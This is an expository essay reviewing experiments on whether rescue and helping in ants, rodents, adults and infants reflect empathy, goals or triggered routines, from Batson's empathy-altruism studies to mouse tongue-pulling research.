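Ants did not bite an empty snare, so the thread alone does not attract bites. They also did not rescue a chilled nestmate, although it was just as trapped as an active one, so rescue depends on something the victim does, probably releasing a scent. But an ant that bites a thread on its nestmate's waist may not recognise that the thread is holding the nestmate.

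Szczuka, Sochacka-Marlowe and colleagues (2024), in *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, tested this with the red wood ant *Formica polyctena*. They fastened the victim by a loop of copper wire round its waist and tied a similar loop, which held nothing in place, to one of its hind legs. An ant that recognised what was trapping its nestmate should have concentrated on the waist loop.

Of the 150 ants tested, 53 tried to help and 36 of these bit or pulled at a loop. Twelve worked only on the waist loop, twelve only on the leg loop and twelve on both. The researchers found no reliable difference in how soon, how often or for how long the ants worked on each loop. Ten of the twelve that worked on both kept switching between them.

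Szczuka and colleagues suggest that the ants were largely trying to remove foreign objects from a nestmate's body, as ants do when they groom away fungal spores or spider silk. Miler and Turza (2021) had rejected this explanation for *Cataglyphis* in an earlier review, *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, because those ants ignored an empty snare. However, an ant that only removes objects from nestmates would also ignore an empty snare.

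The ants in the two-loop experiment may still have been able to tell the loops apart. The leg loop was farther from the victim's body and may have been easier to find. The wire was also too strong to bite through, so even an ant that wanted to free its nestmate might have given up on the waist loop and tried something else. Szczuka and colleagues rightly warn against applying the result to other species. Still, the experiment shows that ants can bite a snare quite accurately without preferring the part that matters for freeing the victim.

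### Scents that start a rescue

In some ants, researchers have identified the cue for rescue. Miler and Turza describe experiments on *Megaponera analis*, which raids termite nests and carries injured nestmates home. When researchers smeared healthy ants with the contents of the glands beside their jaws, returning raiders carried them as if they were injured. Two sulphur compounds from the glands, dimethyl disulfide and dimethyl trisulfide, trigger the response. A similar experiment on *Formica cinerea* had no such effect, so that species' signal may come from a different gland.

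In *Megaponera* ants, carrying the injured home fairly clearly serves to keep them alive. When researchers made injured ants walk home alone, 32% died, compared with 10% of healthy ants. A colony rescues 9 to 15 ants a day.

A false signal shows what starts a rescue, but it doesn't settle whether the rescuer has a goal. An ambulance crew also responds to a hoax call, but it turns back on finding the caller healthy. The raiders picked up ants that could walk perfectly well, which suggests that the scent mattered more to them than the ants' condition. To test this properly, researchers would have to show that the raiders could perceive that condition.

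### Why useful help is not proof of empathy

In 2012 Marco Vasconcelos, Alex Kacelnik and two researchers from the *Cataglyphis* study, Karen Hollis and Elise Nowbahari, compared rescue in ants with a well-known experiment on rats. Ants and rats behaved similarly, digging and biting at whatever held a companion, but the rat researchers attributed this to empathy and the ant researchers did not. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that neither the benefit to the victim nor the precision of the rescue could justify explaining the two cases differently.

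They thought that evidence of empathy must show that the rescuer represents the victim's emotional state and has the goal of improving it. In their view, this required the kinds of test that psychologists use on lever-pressing rats, which change the value of the outcome or whether the action causes it. They knew of no study of animal rescue that had used such tests.

This demanding standard combines two things that can occur separately. A rat might catch its cagemate's distress and bite at the door because of it, without representing the cagemate's relief. It might also want its cagemate out of the tube without sharing any of the cagemate's feelings. But Vasconcelos and colleagues are right that both the shared feeling and the goal need evidence beyond the victim's release.

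### Rats that free a cagemate

Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason published the rat experiment in 2011. They shut one rat in a clear plastic tube, called a restrainer, whose door opened only from the outside, and left its cagemate free in the surrounding arena. Without training, many of the free rats had learned to open the door after about a week, and they kept doing so. They did not open restrainers that were empty or held a toy. When a second restrainer held chocolate, they opened both restrainers about equally quickly. The researchers concluded that empathy motivated the rats.

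The tests with empty and toy-filled restrainers rule out that rats simply enjoy opening doors. They don't rule out a desire for company, since opening the door also gave the free rat someone to play with. The researchers tested for this by having the trapped rat come out into a separate compartment, and free rats still opened the door. But these rats had already learned to open it when doing so brought company, so they might have continued out of habit.

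In 2014 experiments by Alan Silberberg and colleagues, free rats were slow to release a trapped cagemate when the release did not lead to contact, which suggests that company provided much of the reward. Rats also kept trying to open a door that never opened. The trapped cagemate might have triggered a routine, but a rat that wanted its cagemate out might also fail many times before giving up.

In another test of the social-contact explanation, reported by Miler and Turza, Hachiga and colleagues let rats choose between chambers in an E-shaped maze. The rats were as ready to join an unrestrained cagemate as a restrained one. If they had come to help, the restrained one should have attracted them more. But a cagemate that can move about is probably better company, so a wish to help and a wish for company could have cancelled each other out.

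Nobuya Sato and colleagues used water instead of a restrainer. In their 2015 experiments, a rat could open a door to let its cagemate out of a pool and onto dry ground. Most rats learned to do this, but they did not open the door for a dry cagemate. A desire for company alone would have led them to open it in both cases. The dry cagemate did not need help, but it presumably also gave fewer signs of distress, so those signs could have triggered the door-opening.

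Rats that had been in the pool were quicker to let a cagemate out. They may have known how unpleasant it was, but they had also seen the door open from the other side, which could have taught them how to use it. Schwartz and colleagues later argued from their own experiments that rats opened the door mainly for social contact. Others have suggested that the water attracted the rats.

Who a rat helps depends partly on who it grew up with. Miler and Turza describe rats raised by a different strain that, as adults, freed members of the foster strain but not of their own. This fits Schaller's suggestion that familiarity acts as a cue for helping, but a familiar companion could equally trigger a desire to help or a desire for company.

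In most of these studies, exploring rats discovered by chance how to open the door. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, therefore taught rats to open a restrainer for food before testing them with an empty restrainer and then with a cagemate inside. Of the 14 rats in the analysis, 12 freed the cagemate on the first trial. On average, rats opened the door fastest for food, more slowly for the cagemate, and slowest when the restrainer was empty.

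Leftover effects of food training can't easily explain this, because the rats opened the door faster for a cagemate than for an empty restrainer, even though the cagemate tests came later. On the second day with a cagemate, this difference was no longer statistically reliable. The rats were hungry when they worked for food, so the result doesn't show that food matters more to them than freeing a companion. Blystad and colleagues write that their experiment could not separate empathy from social contact, and they call the behaviour "door opening" to avoid implying a motive.

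### A drug that reduces anxiety

If a rat opens the restrainer because its cagemate's distress upsets it, a drug that calms the rat should make it less likely to help. Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016), in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, tested this with midazolam, which doctors use to treat anxiety in people. They gave each rat one session a day for 12 days. Each group that could free a cagemate had 16 rats, and each group that could open a restrainer full of chocolate chips had eight.

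| Injection before each session | Average openings for a cagemate in 12 days | Average openings for chocolate in 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | Not tested |
| Salt solution | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | Not tested |
| Midazolam, low dose | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, high dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Rats on the high dose of midazolam rarely freed their cagemates. They still learned to open the door for chocolate, so the drug had not made them too sleepy or confused to open it. Nadolol, which dampens the body's response to stress but does not enter the brain, made little difference. This suggests that midazolam reduced helping by acting on the brain, not by preventing physical symptoms such as a racing heart.

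The low dose had almost no effect on the number of openings compared with salt solution. The chocolate control also has a weakness. Drugs of this type can increase appetite, and rats opened the door for chocolate much more often with midazolam than without it, so a stronger desire for chocolate might have made up for some general impairment.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that a rat must share its cagemate's distress in order to help. Their results suggest that emotion plays a part, but midazolam might also have made company less attractive. They also taped the restrainer shut for 40 minutes and measured how much a stress hormone rose in the watching rats. In later sessions, the rats with the largest rises were the slowest to open the door, and differences in the hormone accounted for about half the variation in speed. Distress may therefore encourage helping when it is mild but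 interfere when it is strong.

Even if distress is necessary for helping, it might directly trigger biting and pushing at the door, or it might make the rat want to relieve its own distress or free its cagemate. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledge that it "remains debatable" whether the free rat intends to benefit the trapped one.

They also found that opening the door was rewarding. Uninjected rats that opened the door did so again the next day on 78 of 81 occasions. The reward could have been company, the end of the distress or the sight of a free cagemate. Some rats that opened the door this regularly may also have been acting out of habit, but no one has used devaluation to test this.

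### Mice that are interested in the tube

Mice also free cagemates from plastic tubes, by gnawing through the paper lid. Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues (2019), in *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice*, tested whether the tube itself might attract the mice. The mice left the lid alone when a transparent tube held a ball of yarn, but when white tape hid the yarn, they opened the tube about as quickly as one containing a cagemate.

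In another test, two cagemates were trapped in separate tubes. Mice that had freed one took much longer to free the other, and some never did. Instead, they spent time in the tube they had just opened. Mice also entered an open, empty tube more often when it was near a trapped cagemate than when it was farther away.

Ueno and colleagues conclude that the mice acted out of interest in the cagemate and the tube rather than empathy. The opaque tube test doesn't establish this, because a mouse may explore a closed tube for one reason and open a cagemate's tube for another. They also gave mice oxytocin, which they expected to increase empathy, and saw no effect on how quickly the mice opened the lid. This is also weak evidence, because it depends on the oxytocin having increased empathy as expected.

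The delay before the second rescue is more informative, because a mouse that wanted both cagemates free would have had a reason to move on to the other tube. A mouse that wanted company already had it after the first rescue, and one that was interested in the tube could now go inside. Ueno and colleagues found that a second free mouse did not slow the opening of a lid. They therefore favour interest in the tube as the explanation, though a companion that was already loose and one just freed from a tube may not be equally distracting.

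### Mice that pull a cagemate's tongue

In 2025 two research teams reported that mice bite and pull at the tongues of unconscious companions. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, placed a mouse with an anaesthetised cagemate. The mouse sniffed and groomed the cagemate and licked its eyes, but spent more time gripping the cagemate's tongue in its teeth and pulling it out. Anaesthetised mice got back on their feet sooner with this attention than when left alone.

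To find out why, the researchers pinched the tongue, a hind paw or the back of other anaesthetised mice. Only pinching the tongue made them recover faster. The researchers then traced a pathway from the tongue to a part of the brainstem that helps to wake the brain, and blocking this pathway removed the benefit. Activating a circuit in the helper's brain increased tongue-pulling, and inhibiting that circuit reduced it.

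These experiments explain well how tongue-pulling wakes a mouse, but not why the other mouse does it, since a triggered routine and a represented goal would both need brain circuits to produce the movements. Waking others also may not be the function of the behaviour. For it to be, the ancestors of mice must have met unconscious companions often enough, and benefited from reviving them.

The other team, Sun and colleagues, reported in *Science* that mice licked and pulled at the mouths of unconscious cagemates much more than at those of active ones. In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, Arakawa (2025) objects that Sun's team did not lay all the unresponsive mice in the same position. The team laid unconscious and dead mice on their backs, and their cagemates responded strongly to both. It laid "sleeping" mice, which had apparently also been anaesthetised,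 on their bellies, and their cagemates mostly left them alone.

Mice seldom lie on their backs. Arakawa suggests that this posture draws another mouse to the animal's face, where an open mouth prompts it to groom and to remove anything that seems out of place. Pulling the tongue would then be a side effect of cleaning the mouth. This resembles Szczuka's explanation of why ants bite at wire loops.

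Arakawa also argues that anyone who credits these mice with an intention to rescue must credit mice that eat their young with a murderous impulse. This argument is weaker, since one behaviour can have a goal behind it even if another does not. But the problem with posture is real. Researchers could address it by laying anaesthetised, sleeping and dead mice in both positions, with their mouths open in some cases and shut in others.

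Cao and colleagues found that mice did not pull the tongues of dead companions, whereas Sun's mice did respond to dead ones. If mice pull only the tongues of living animals, they must be responding to more than an open mouth. They could be responding to a simple cue such as warmth or breathing, so this would still not show that they want the other mouse to wake up.

### From retrieving pups to helping adults

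The psychologist Stephanie Preston argues that mammals' helping of adults evolved from a mother's urge to retrieve her young. When a young rodent strays from the nest, it makes high-pitched calls, and its mother picks it up in her mouth and carries it back. In Preston's view, an adult should arouse the same urge if it resembles a helpless infant, for example because it is vulnerable, visibly distressed and in immediate need of something the observer can provide.

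In Preston's theory, the brain systems that make an animal approach an infant compete with others that make it keep away. Female rats that have never given birth often avoid pups at first, but begin to retrieve them after several days with them. The theory therefore predicts that animals will sometimes ignore or avoid a companion in need, especially if they are afraid or don't know what to do. This could help explain why the most stressed rats were slow to open the restrainer.

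Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, measured how much female mice would put up with to retrieve pups. They placed three pups on the far side of a pool that was dry or held 3 or 20 millimetres of water, which mice dislike. They tested ten mothers and ten virgins that had lived with the mothers and cared for pups. The mice were quicker to cross when pups were on the other side. In the deeper water, the virgins performed better than the mothers, although they were clumsier and often dropped the pups.

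In a second experiment, Prokofeva and colleagues put the pups in tubes with paper lids, as Ueno and colleagues had done with adults. Four virgin mice opened both tubes, and all four carried pups back to the nest. Three brought back at least one pup before opening the second tube. Prokofeva and colleagues infer that these mice were trying to rescue the pups and were not just interested in the tubes.

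That is a reasonable conclusion about the tubes, though it rests on only four mice, all of which had practised for up to four days. It is less clear that the mice represented the goal of having the pups safe in the nest. The smell or sound of a pup could have prompted them to open the tube, and the sight of the exposed pup could have prompted them to carry it home. Smith's mud wasps completed a much longer sequence in this way. The pup's cues might also have triggered a goal that the mice then pursued across the water, as Piccinini and Schulz suggest happens when parents hear a baby cry.

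The experiment shows that infants can motivate females other than their mothers to overcome an obstacle, as one would expect if Preston is right. But it involved retrieving pups, so it doesn't test her claim about helping adults. A more direct test would be to silence the medial preoptic area, a part of the brain that mammals need for infant care. If this also stopped rats from freeing adult cagemates, but left their interest in company intact, infant care and helping adults would probably share a mechanism. That mechanism could still be either a triggered routine or the pursuit of a represented goal.

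### A test of whether relief matters

All these experiments changed the victim, the cues it gave off or the company it provided. None kept the cues and company the same while changing whether the rescuer's action would benefit the victim. An animal whose goal is to relieve its companion should respond to that change, but one that follows cues or wants company should not.

Researchers could run such a test by adapting outcome devaluation. Suppose a rat has two levers, and its cagemate is in a restrainer behind a clear wall. One lever releases the cagemate into a striped box and the other into a plain box. Both boxes are comfortable, and the two rats spend the same short time together after either release. The free rat therefore has equal reason to press each lever, whether it wants company or wants its cagemate out.

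The researchers then let the free rat explore both boxes alone. A glaring light, which rats dislike, now comes on whenever a rat enters the striped box. Finally, the free rat returns to the levers while its cagemate sits in the restrainer as before. The levers now do nothing, so the rat's choice of lever does not affect the cagemate's cries, smell or distance.

A rat might avoid the lever for the striped box only because the box now has unpleasant associations. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with an empty restrainer. The explanations then predict different results:

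| What drives the pressing | Cagemate in the restrainer | Empty restrainer |
|---|---|---|
| The cagemate's cries trigger a routine | No preference between levers | Little pressing |
| The rat wants company | No preference between levers | Little pressing |
| The rat dislikes anything linked to the striped box | Avoids the lever for the striped box | Avoids the lever for the striped box |
| The rat wants its cagemate to be comfortable | Avoids the lever for the striped box | No preference between levers |

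If rats hardly touch the levers when the restrainer is empty, the researchers would need another control, such as a restrainer that releases a food pellet into one of the boxes before the rat can collect it.

A rat could also fail because it never understood what the levers did. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, raise a similar problem with experiments in which animals choose whether a partner gets food. Many such studies let the animals experience the results of each choice but never check that they understood them. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues also warn that too much training can inflate the number of helpful choices. In the lever test, researchers could check understanding by letting the rat use the same levers to choose a box for itself. If it kept itself out of the glare but sent its cagemate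 into it half the time, it would understand the levers but apparently not be acting for its cagemate's comfort.

A rat that passed the test would have shown that it represents its cagemate's situation and acts to improve it. The test would not show why the rat helps, because the rat might want its cagemate to be comfortable only to avoid hearing more cries.

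## Helping in children and adults

Someone who helps only to stop hearing cries should be just as willing to walk out of earshot. Batson used this reasoning in a series of experiments. He offered people who felt empathy for a stranger an easier way to get something they might want from helping, then checked whether they still helped.

### How Batson inferred a purpose

Batson and Shaw (1991) explain the method with an example in *Evidence for Altruism*. Suzie loves music, and one morning she is unusually attentive to her rich colleague Frank. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets. If she then walks past Frank to invite John, Frank can infer that she wanted the concert.

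Helping is ambiguous in the same way, because it usually benefits the helper as well as the person in need. Researchers can separate the two benefits by letting some people get the helper's benefit without helping. If those people stop helping, their purpose was probably to benefit themselves.

Batson and four colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1981. They had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine, actually an actress on videotape, who seemed to be receiving electric shocks and reacting badly to them. After two rounds, the researchers asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students knew that they would have to go on watching if they refused, while the others knew they could stop. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. It made her values and interests look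 either similar to the student's own or very different.

| | Helped when they could stop watching | Helped when they had to go on watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Students who had little in common with Elaine mostly helped only if they would otherwise have had to watch her suffer. Those who resembled her helped about equally often whether or not they could avoid watching, so they weren't just trying to escape an unpleasant sight. Each percentage comes from only 11 students, but Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments. They add that easy escape reduces helping among people who feel mainly anxious and upset rather than sympathetic.

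Rats may be more like the anxious people. *Why help others?* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) describes an experiment in which free rats took longer to release a trapped rat if they could retreat into a dark chamber. But rats like dark places, so the chamber may have attracted them whether or not the trapped rat upset them.

Leaving the room doesn't make people forget what they have seen. A student who expected to feel guilty about Elaine afterwards had a selfish reason to help even if she could leave. Batson and other researchers therefore used the same method to test for other selfish purposes:

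| Possible purpose | What the researchers changed | What empathic people did |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid disapproval | Some participants believed that nobody would know if they refused to help a lonely young woman | They still helped more than less empathic people |
| To avoid guilt | Some participants saw that five of the seven people asked before them had refused | They helped at a high rate either way |
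| To avoid guilt | Some participants could put a refusal down to preferring one kind of puzzle to another | They helped at a high rate either way |
| To feel proud of helping | For some participants, chance removed the other person's need before they could act | Their mood improved as it did when they helped |

Smith, Keating and Stotland suggested in 1989 that empathic people help for another purpose, to share the other person's joy at being better off. If so, empathy should increase helping only among people who expect to hear the outcome. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* reports three experiments that did not support this. In two of them, participants learned that a person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of having improved, then chose whether to get news of her. If empathic participants wanted to share her joy, they should have chosen to get news most often when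 she was likely to have improved, but their choices did not follow this pattern.

### Two experiments that disagree about mood

Researchers have had more trouble ruling out a wish to feel better as a motive for helping. In 1988, Schaller and Cialdini led some empathic people to expect something that would soon cheer them up more easily than helping would. According to Schaller, these people helped less than empathic people who had no such expectation, which would make sense if empathic people help partly to cheer themselves up.

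Batson and colleagues tested the same idea in 1989 with a somewhat different procedure. Participants who felt empathy helped at a high rate whether or not they expected their mood to improve anyway.

Schaller's chapter suggests a possible reason why the two results conflict. He remarks that Batson's participants could have improved their mood without helping "if they thought about it". Sadness tends to make people think more carefully, so perhaps the participants in the 1988 experiment were sadder, or the promised treat was more on their minds. Researchers could check this by asking people what they were thinking about when they decided whether to help. Without that check, the difference might equally be due to chance or to some detail of the procedures. The two experiments leave open how often people help to improve their mood, though the second shows that empathy can increase helping even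 when improving their mood gives people little reason to help.

### Whether there was any purpose

Batson tests possible selfish purposes for helping one at a time and, when none explains the results, concludes that empathic people help for the other person's sake. But as Schaller objected, helping without any purpose would produce the same results. Batson and Shaw accept that an automatic act with no goal is neither altruistic nor egoistic, yet they leave such acts out of the explanations they compare.

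Three of the experiments that Batson and colleagues published in 1988 give more evidence about the helpers' motives. In one, participants could volunteer to take a stranger's remaining shocks, but only if they passed a test. The researchers told some of them that most students passed and others that most students failed. Someone who only wanted to avoid blame could volunteer for the hard test and not try, since nobody would blame her for failing. Less empathic participants performed worse when they thought the test was hard, while empathic participants performed better.

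An impulse to say yes would have been satisfied as soon as the participant volunteered. The empathic participants then worked harder when the obstacle to helping was greater, which is good evidence that they had a goal. This doesn't refute Schaller, because he accepts that empathy can activate the goal "help that person", and someone with only that goal would also have tried to pass.

Another of the experiments tested what would satisfy empathic people. Participants expected to be able to save somebody from electric shocks without sacrificing anything themselves. Some then learned that they would not get the chance, and some learned that the person would no longer receive shocks. Empathic participants felt better if the person was spared, even when they had done nothing to cause this. If they had only wanted to be the one who helped, losing the opportunity should have disappointed them.

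This suggests that they cared about the outcome, which Batson's hypothesis requires and Schaller's does not. But people can be pleased by an outcome that doesn't guide their actions, as when a football fan watching at home is delighted that her team has scored. The news that the person was safe may also have simply ended the unpleasant feeling the danger had caused.

The third experiment tested for the purpose more directly. Participants heard about a young woman whose parents had died and who was struggling to avoid putting her younger brother and sister up for adoption. While deciding whether to help her, they named the ink colour of various words, which people do more slowly when a word relates to something they are thinking about. Empathic participants who were slower on words such as "needy" and "adopt" tended to help more, but slowness on words about rewards, such as "proud", or punishments,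 such as "guilt", was not linked to more helping.

This experiment came closer to direct evidence of an altruistic purpose than Schaller acknowledged. However, the words described the woman's trouble, which people have to register before they can respond to it, even by reflex. Words for the result of helping, such as "together" or "home", would have been better evidence that the participants had that result in mind.

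### When helping is painful

Schaller cited a 1983 experiment by Batson and four colleagues to support his prediction about helping that demands a lot of the helper. Empathy made no difference in that experiment when the helper would have to suffer a lot, even though the stranger would go on suffering badly if nobody helped.

Batson and Shaw say that even altruistically motivated people weigh the benefit of helping against the burden on themselves, and do not help if the burden is greater. Suppose that ending a stranger's electric shocks is worth 6 to someone with a lot of empathy and 2 to someone with little. If taking mild shocks in the stranger's place is a burden of 4 to each of them, only the empathic person will help. If the shocks are severe and the burden is 9, neither will. Empathy then no longer affects whether they help, but the empathic person wants the stranger's suffering to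 end as much as before.

The 1983 result therefore fits both accounts. The accounts differ over what the empathic person wants after she has refused to help. If she had a goal but the burden of helping outweighed it, she should still be keen to end the stranger's shocks in an easier way, such as by giving up her payment for the experiment. If she had only an automatic impulse to help, and careful thought interrupted it, there is no reason to expect her to look for another way. Batson and Shaw suggest that an unfulfilled wish to help slowly fades, and that people may also get rid of it by denying that the other person is in need or by thinking less of that person. Researchers would therefore have to offer the easier way soon after the refusal.

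### Deciding quickly

Making help more burdensome is a poor way to test Schaller's account because it gives people both a reason to think and a reason to refuse. A better test would keep the burden the same and change only how much people think. Experiments on time pressure do this, though they were not designed to study empathy.

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people are more generous when they decide quickly. In their main experiments, four strangers each received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the contents and divided them equally among the four. Each cent a player put in returned only half a cent to that player, but the group earned the most if everyone put in everything. People who had to choose within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long. Rand and colleagues concluded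 that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish.

In 2017, 21 laboratories published a joint attempt to repeat one of these experiments. Time pressure made almost no difference. People under pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. About two-thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who had broken the time limits, the time-pressure group contributed about 10 points more. But people who decide within ten seconds may be more generous, or less confused by the rules, than those who don't, so leaving out the slow ones can create a difference that time pressure did not cause.

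Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments that tried to make people rely on intuition by putting them under time pressure, giving them something else to think about, tiring them or telling them to follow their feelings. On average, intuition slightly increased cooperation, but there was no detectable effect without the six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion.

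This counts against the idea that people are generous by reflex, but it has limited bearing on empathy. Nobody in these games was ill, in pain or in danger, so there was little to arouse sympathy. The six exceptions are the most relevant to Schaller's view that an emotion triggers helping. However, participants told to decide with their hearts may guess that the researchers hope for generosity. To test Schaller's prediction, researchers would have to arouse empathy for a particular person in some participants and not in others, then vary how long people in both groups had to decide. If he is right, extra time should weaken the effect of empathy.

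Even that result would not show that fast helpers lacked a goal. With more time, a helper might think of other things she wants, such as getting home by six, and these could outweigh her wish to help.

### Choosing whether to feel empathy

In Schaller's account, cues such as a familiar face automatically arouse empathy. Batson and Shaw describe a less automatic process, in which people feel empathy only if they see that someone is in need and imagine how that person is affected. A researcher can ask people to imagine this, and people can also tell themselves to.

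Jamil Zaki argued in 2014 that whether people empathize often depends on what they want. They may avoid empathy because it is painful or could cost them money, and they may seek it because it brings them closer to others or makes them look kind.

Daryl Cameron and colleagues tested this in 2019 by having participants repeatedly choose between two decks of cards showing pictures of people. With one deck, participants were asked to share the pictured person's feelings, and with the other, only to describe the person's outward appearance. Helping was not part of the task, so nobody had to fear being asked for money. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people generally preferred to avoid the empathy deck. They found empathy tiring and thought they were bad at it. When the researchers led participants to believe they were good at empathy, the preference disappeared.

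People also seem to anticipate what empathy will make them do. In a 1994 experiment by Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd, students chose between two versions of an appeal on behalf of a homeless man, one more moving than the other. Those who knew they would later get a chance to give him a lot of their time were less likely to choose the more moving version.

These findings count against the first link in Schaller's chain, at least if cues are supposed to produce empathy every time. They are weaker evidence about the link from empathy to helping. A dieter may take a longer route home to avoid the smell of a bakery because she knows she can't stop it from making her want a bun. Similarly, the students who avoided the moving appeal may have expected it either to trigger an impulse to help or to make them care what happened to the man.

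### Kinship, need and willingness to sacrifice

Good evidence supports Schaller's view that people respond to cues when they decide whom to help. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides studied how people recognise their brothers and sisters. An older child can see its mother caring for a new baby, which is a reliable sign that the baby is a sibling. A younger child never saw the older one being cared for as a baby, so it has to rely on another cue, such as how many years they have lived together. The researchers asked adults how many favours they did for a particular sibling and whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling.

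Younger siblings were more willing to help the longer they had lived with the other child. Among older siblings who had seen their mother care for the baby, years together made no difference. People thus seem to use the better cue, seeing their mother care for the baby, when they have it, and ignore the weaker one. They can do this without knowing it, since few people would say that they would give their brother a kidney because they had seen their mother hold him as a baby.

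In *The ecological rationality of helping others*, Sznycer, Delton and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in how people treat strangers. They reasoned that helping a stranger could have been worthwhile for human ancestors if it began a lasting friendship. Need is a sign that help would be valuable, but people who never return favours are sometimes in need too, so a stranger's willingness to make sacrifices should be a better sign of a good future friend.

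In their first study, 132 students read a note from a supposed partner, who either was happy and planning to study abroad or had been ill for most of a year and could not afford the extra time to finish a degree. The students then made ten choices between money for themselves and $19 for the partner. On average, they would give up about $5 to provide the $19 if the partner was happy, and about $11 if the partner was in need. Those who felt more compassion would give up more (correlation 0.35). Each student had only a 1-in-36 chance that the researchers would carry out one of the choices, so the expected sacrifice was much smaller than these amounts.

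In the second study, 156 students also saw ten choices that the partner had supposedly made about them. Some partners had given up a lot of money for the student's benefit, and others had given up nothing. The researchers arranged the choices so that the student received the same amount in both cases. The students would give up $13 to give $21 to a partner who had made sacrifices for them, but only $6 if the partner had not.

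Need had no detectable effect on how students treated the willing partners (p = .67), but it increased what they gave up for unwilling ones (p = .041), perhaps because an unwilling partner in need might have been too poor to be generous. Sznycer and colleagues conclude that people sometimes ignore need in favour of willingness to sacrifice. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because a direct test of whether need mattered more for unwilling than for willing partners was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .10).

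The students might have forgotten about the partner's need after learning how generous the partner was. So in a third study, all 86 students had a partner in need and rated their compassion after seeing the partner's choices. They felt almost the same compassion for willing and unwilling partners (4.2 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7). But they would give up about $14 for a willing partner and $9 for an unwilling one, a difference that just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). The more compassionate students did not reliably give up more in either the second or the third study.

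This counts against the idea that empathy automatically triggers helping. If it did, students with equal compassion should have been about equally generous, and more compassionate students should have given up more. Schaller could reply that ten questions about money encourage people to calculate, so their reasoning overrode their compassionate impulse. But then that impulse cannot be very strong, since the choices were unlikely to cost them anything.

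### How a cue can set the value of a goal

Sznycer and colleagues measure generosity by dividing the amount that a person will give up by the amount that the other person will receive:

welfare trade-off ratio = amount given up ÷ amount delivered

Someone with a ratio of 0.5 towards a stranger will give up as much as $9.50 to provide the stranger with $19, but will not give up $10. In the first study, the average ratio was 0.26 for happy partners and 0.60 for partners in need.

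A cue could work through a goal, as a baby's cry does in Piccinini and Schulz's account. A familiar face, a sad story or a generous gesture might raise the ratio without the person noticing. She would then give the other person's welfare more weight when comparing the results of her possible actions.

The students' behaviour in the second study fits this better than a simple routine. They could not see or hear a partner's generosity, so they had to work it out from a list of amounts, by noticing what the partner had given up as well as what they themselves had received. However, the ratio only summarises people's choices. It doesn't prove that they multiply a stranger's gain by 0.6 in their heads, or that they value the gain for the stranger's sake. Someone who hoped to make a useful friend might choose the same way, although the researchers had told the students that nobody would find out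 what they chose.

### Infants who help

Infants have had much less time than adults to learn that helping is rewarded. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that most 18-month-olds help an adult they hardly know. In their experiment, an adult dropped things and could not reach them, let a book slide off a pile, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of books. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, usually without being asked. They handed him what he had dropped, put the book back on the pile or opened the cabinet. They did so less often in similar situations where he had no problem, such as when he threw something down on purpose.

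The infants used different actions to solve different problems, so a single triggered movement can't explain their behaviour. They may still have learned a separate routine for each situation. Audun Dahl found that parents often encourage children aged 11 to 25 months to help with household tasks and praise them when they do. A child who has often handed her father his socks might hand over a pencil when a stranger reaches for it.

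Warneken, Tomasello and colleagues also found that offering infants a reward did not make them help more. Later, children who had been rewarded for helping were less likely to help again than children who had not. The children were therefore probably not helping to get toys or treats. But they could still have been helping out of habit, because a habit can persist without a reward.

Whether children helped depended partly on what they had to give up. Infants of 18 months helped even when they had to get round obstacles. When Margarita Svetlova and colleagues asked children to give up a favourite possession of their own, such as a hair clip, 30-month-olds often did so, but 18-month-olds rarely did. This result is ambiguous in the same way as Batson's with painful shocks. The younger children may have lacked the goal of helping, or they may have had it but wanted more to keep the possession.

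Toddlers also seem less selective than the students in Sznycer's studies. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged two and a half could pull a lever that rewarded both them and another child, or one that rewarded only them. Most rewarded both, and it made no difference whether the other child had previously done the same for them. They gave up nothing by sharing, however, so they had little reason to be selective.

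Batson (2009) wrote that much of the helping by children and nonhuman primates probably does not depend on empathy. He thought that such helping might have no altruistic purpose, or an altruistic purpose that comes from something other than empathic concern.

Slight social cues may affect whether infants help, though. The Association for Psychological Science's *Evidence that Priming Affiliation Increases Helping Behavior in Infants* describes an experiment in which Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter showed 18-month-olds photographs of household objects such as a teapot. Some infants saw two small dolls facing each other in the background. Others saw the dolls back to back, a single doll or wooden blocks. A researcher then dropped a bundle of sticks. Infants who had seen the dolls facing each other were three times as likely as the others to help without prompting.

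The comparison with dolls standing back to back is a good control because it rules out the possibility that any two dolls would have the same effect. But the result needs independent confirmation, especially since close replications of priming experiments with adults have often failed. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck found a similar effect with a more substantial cue. Infants helped an experimenter more after rolling a ball back and forth with her than after playing alongside her. In both experiments, the cue may have made the infants want to help, or it may have made them more likely to carry out a routine.

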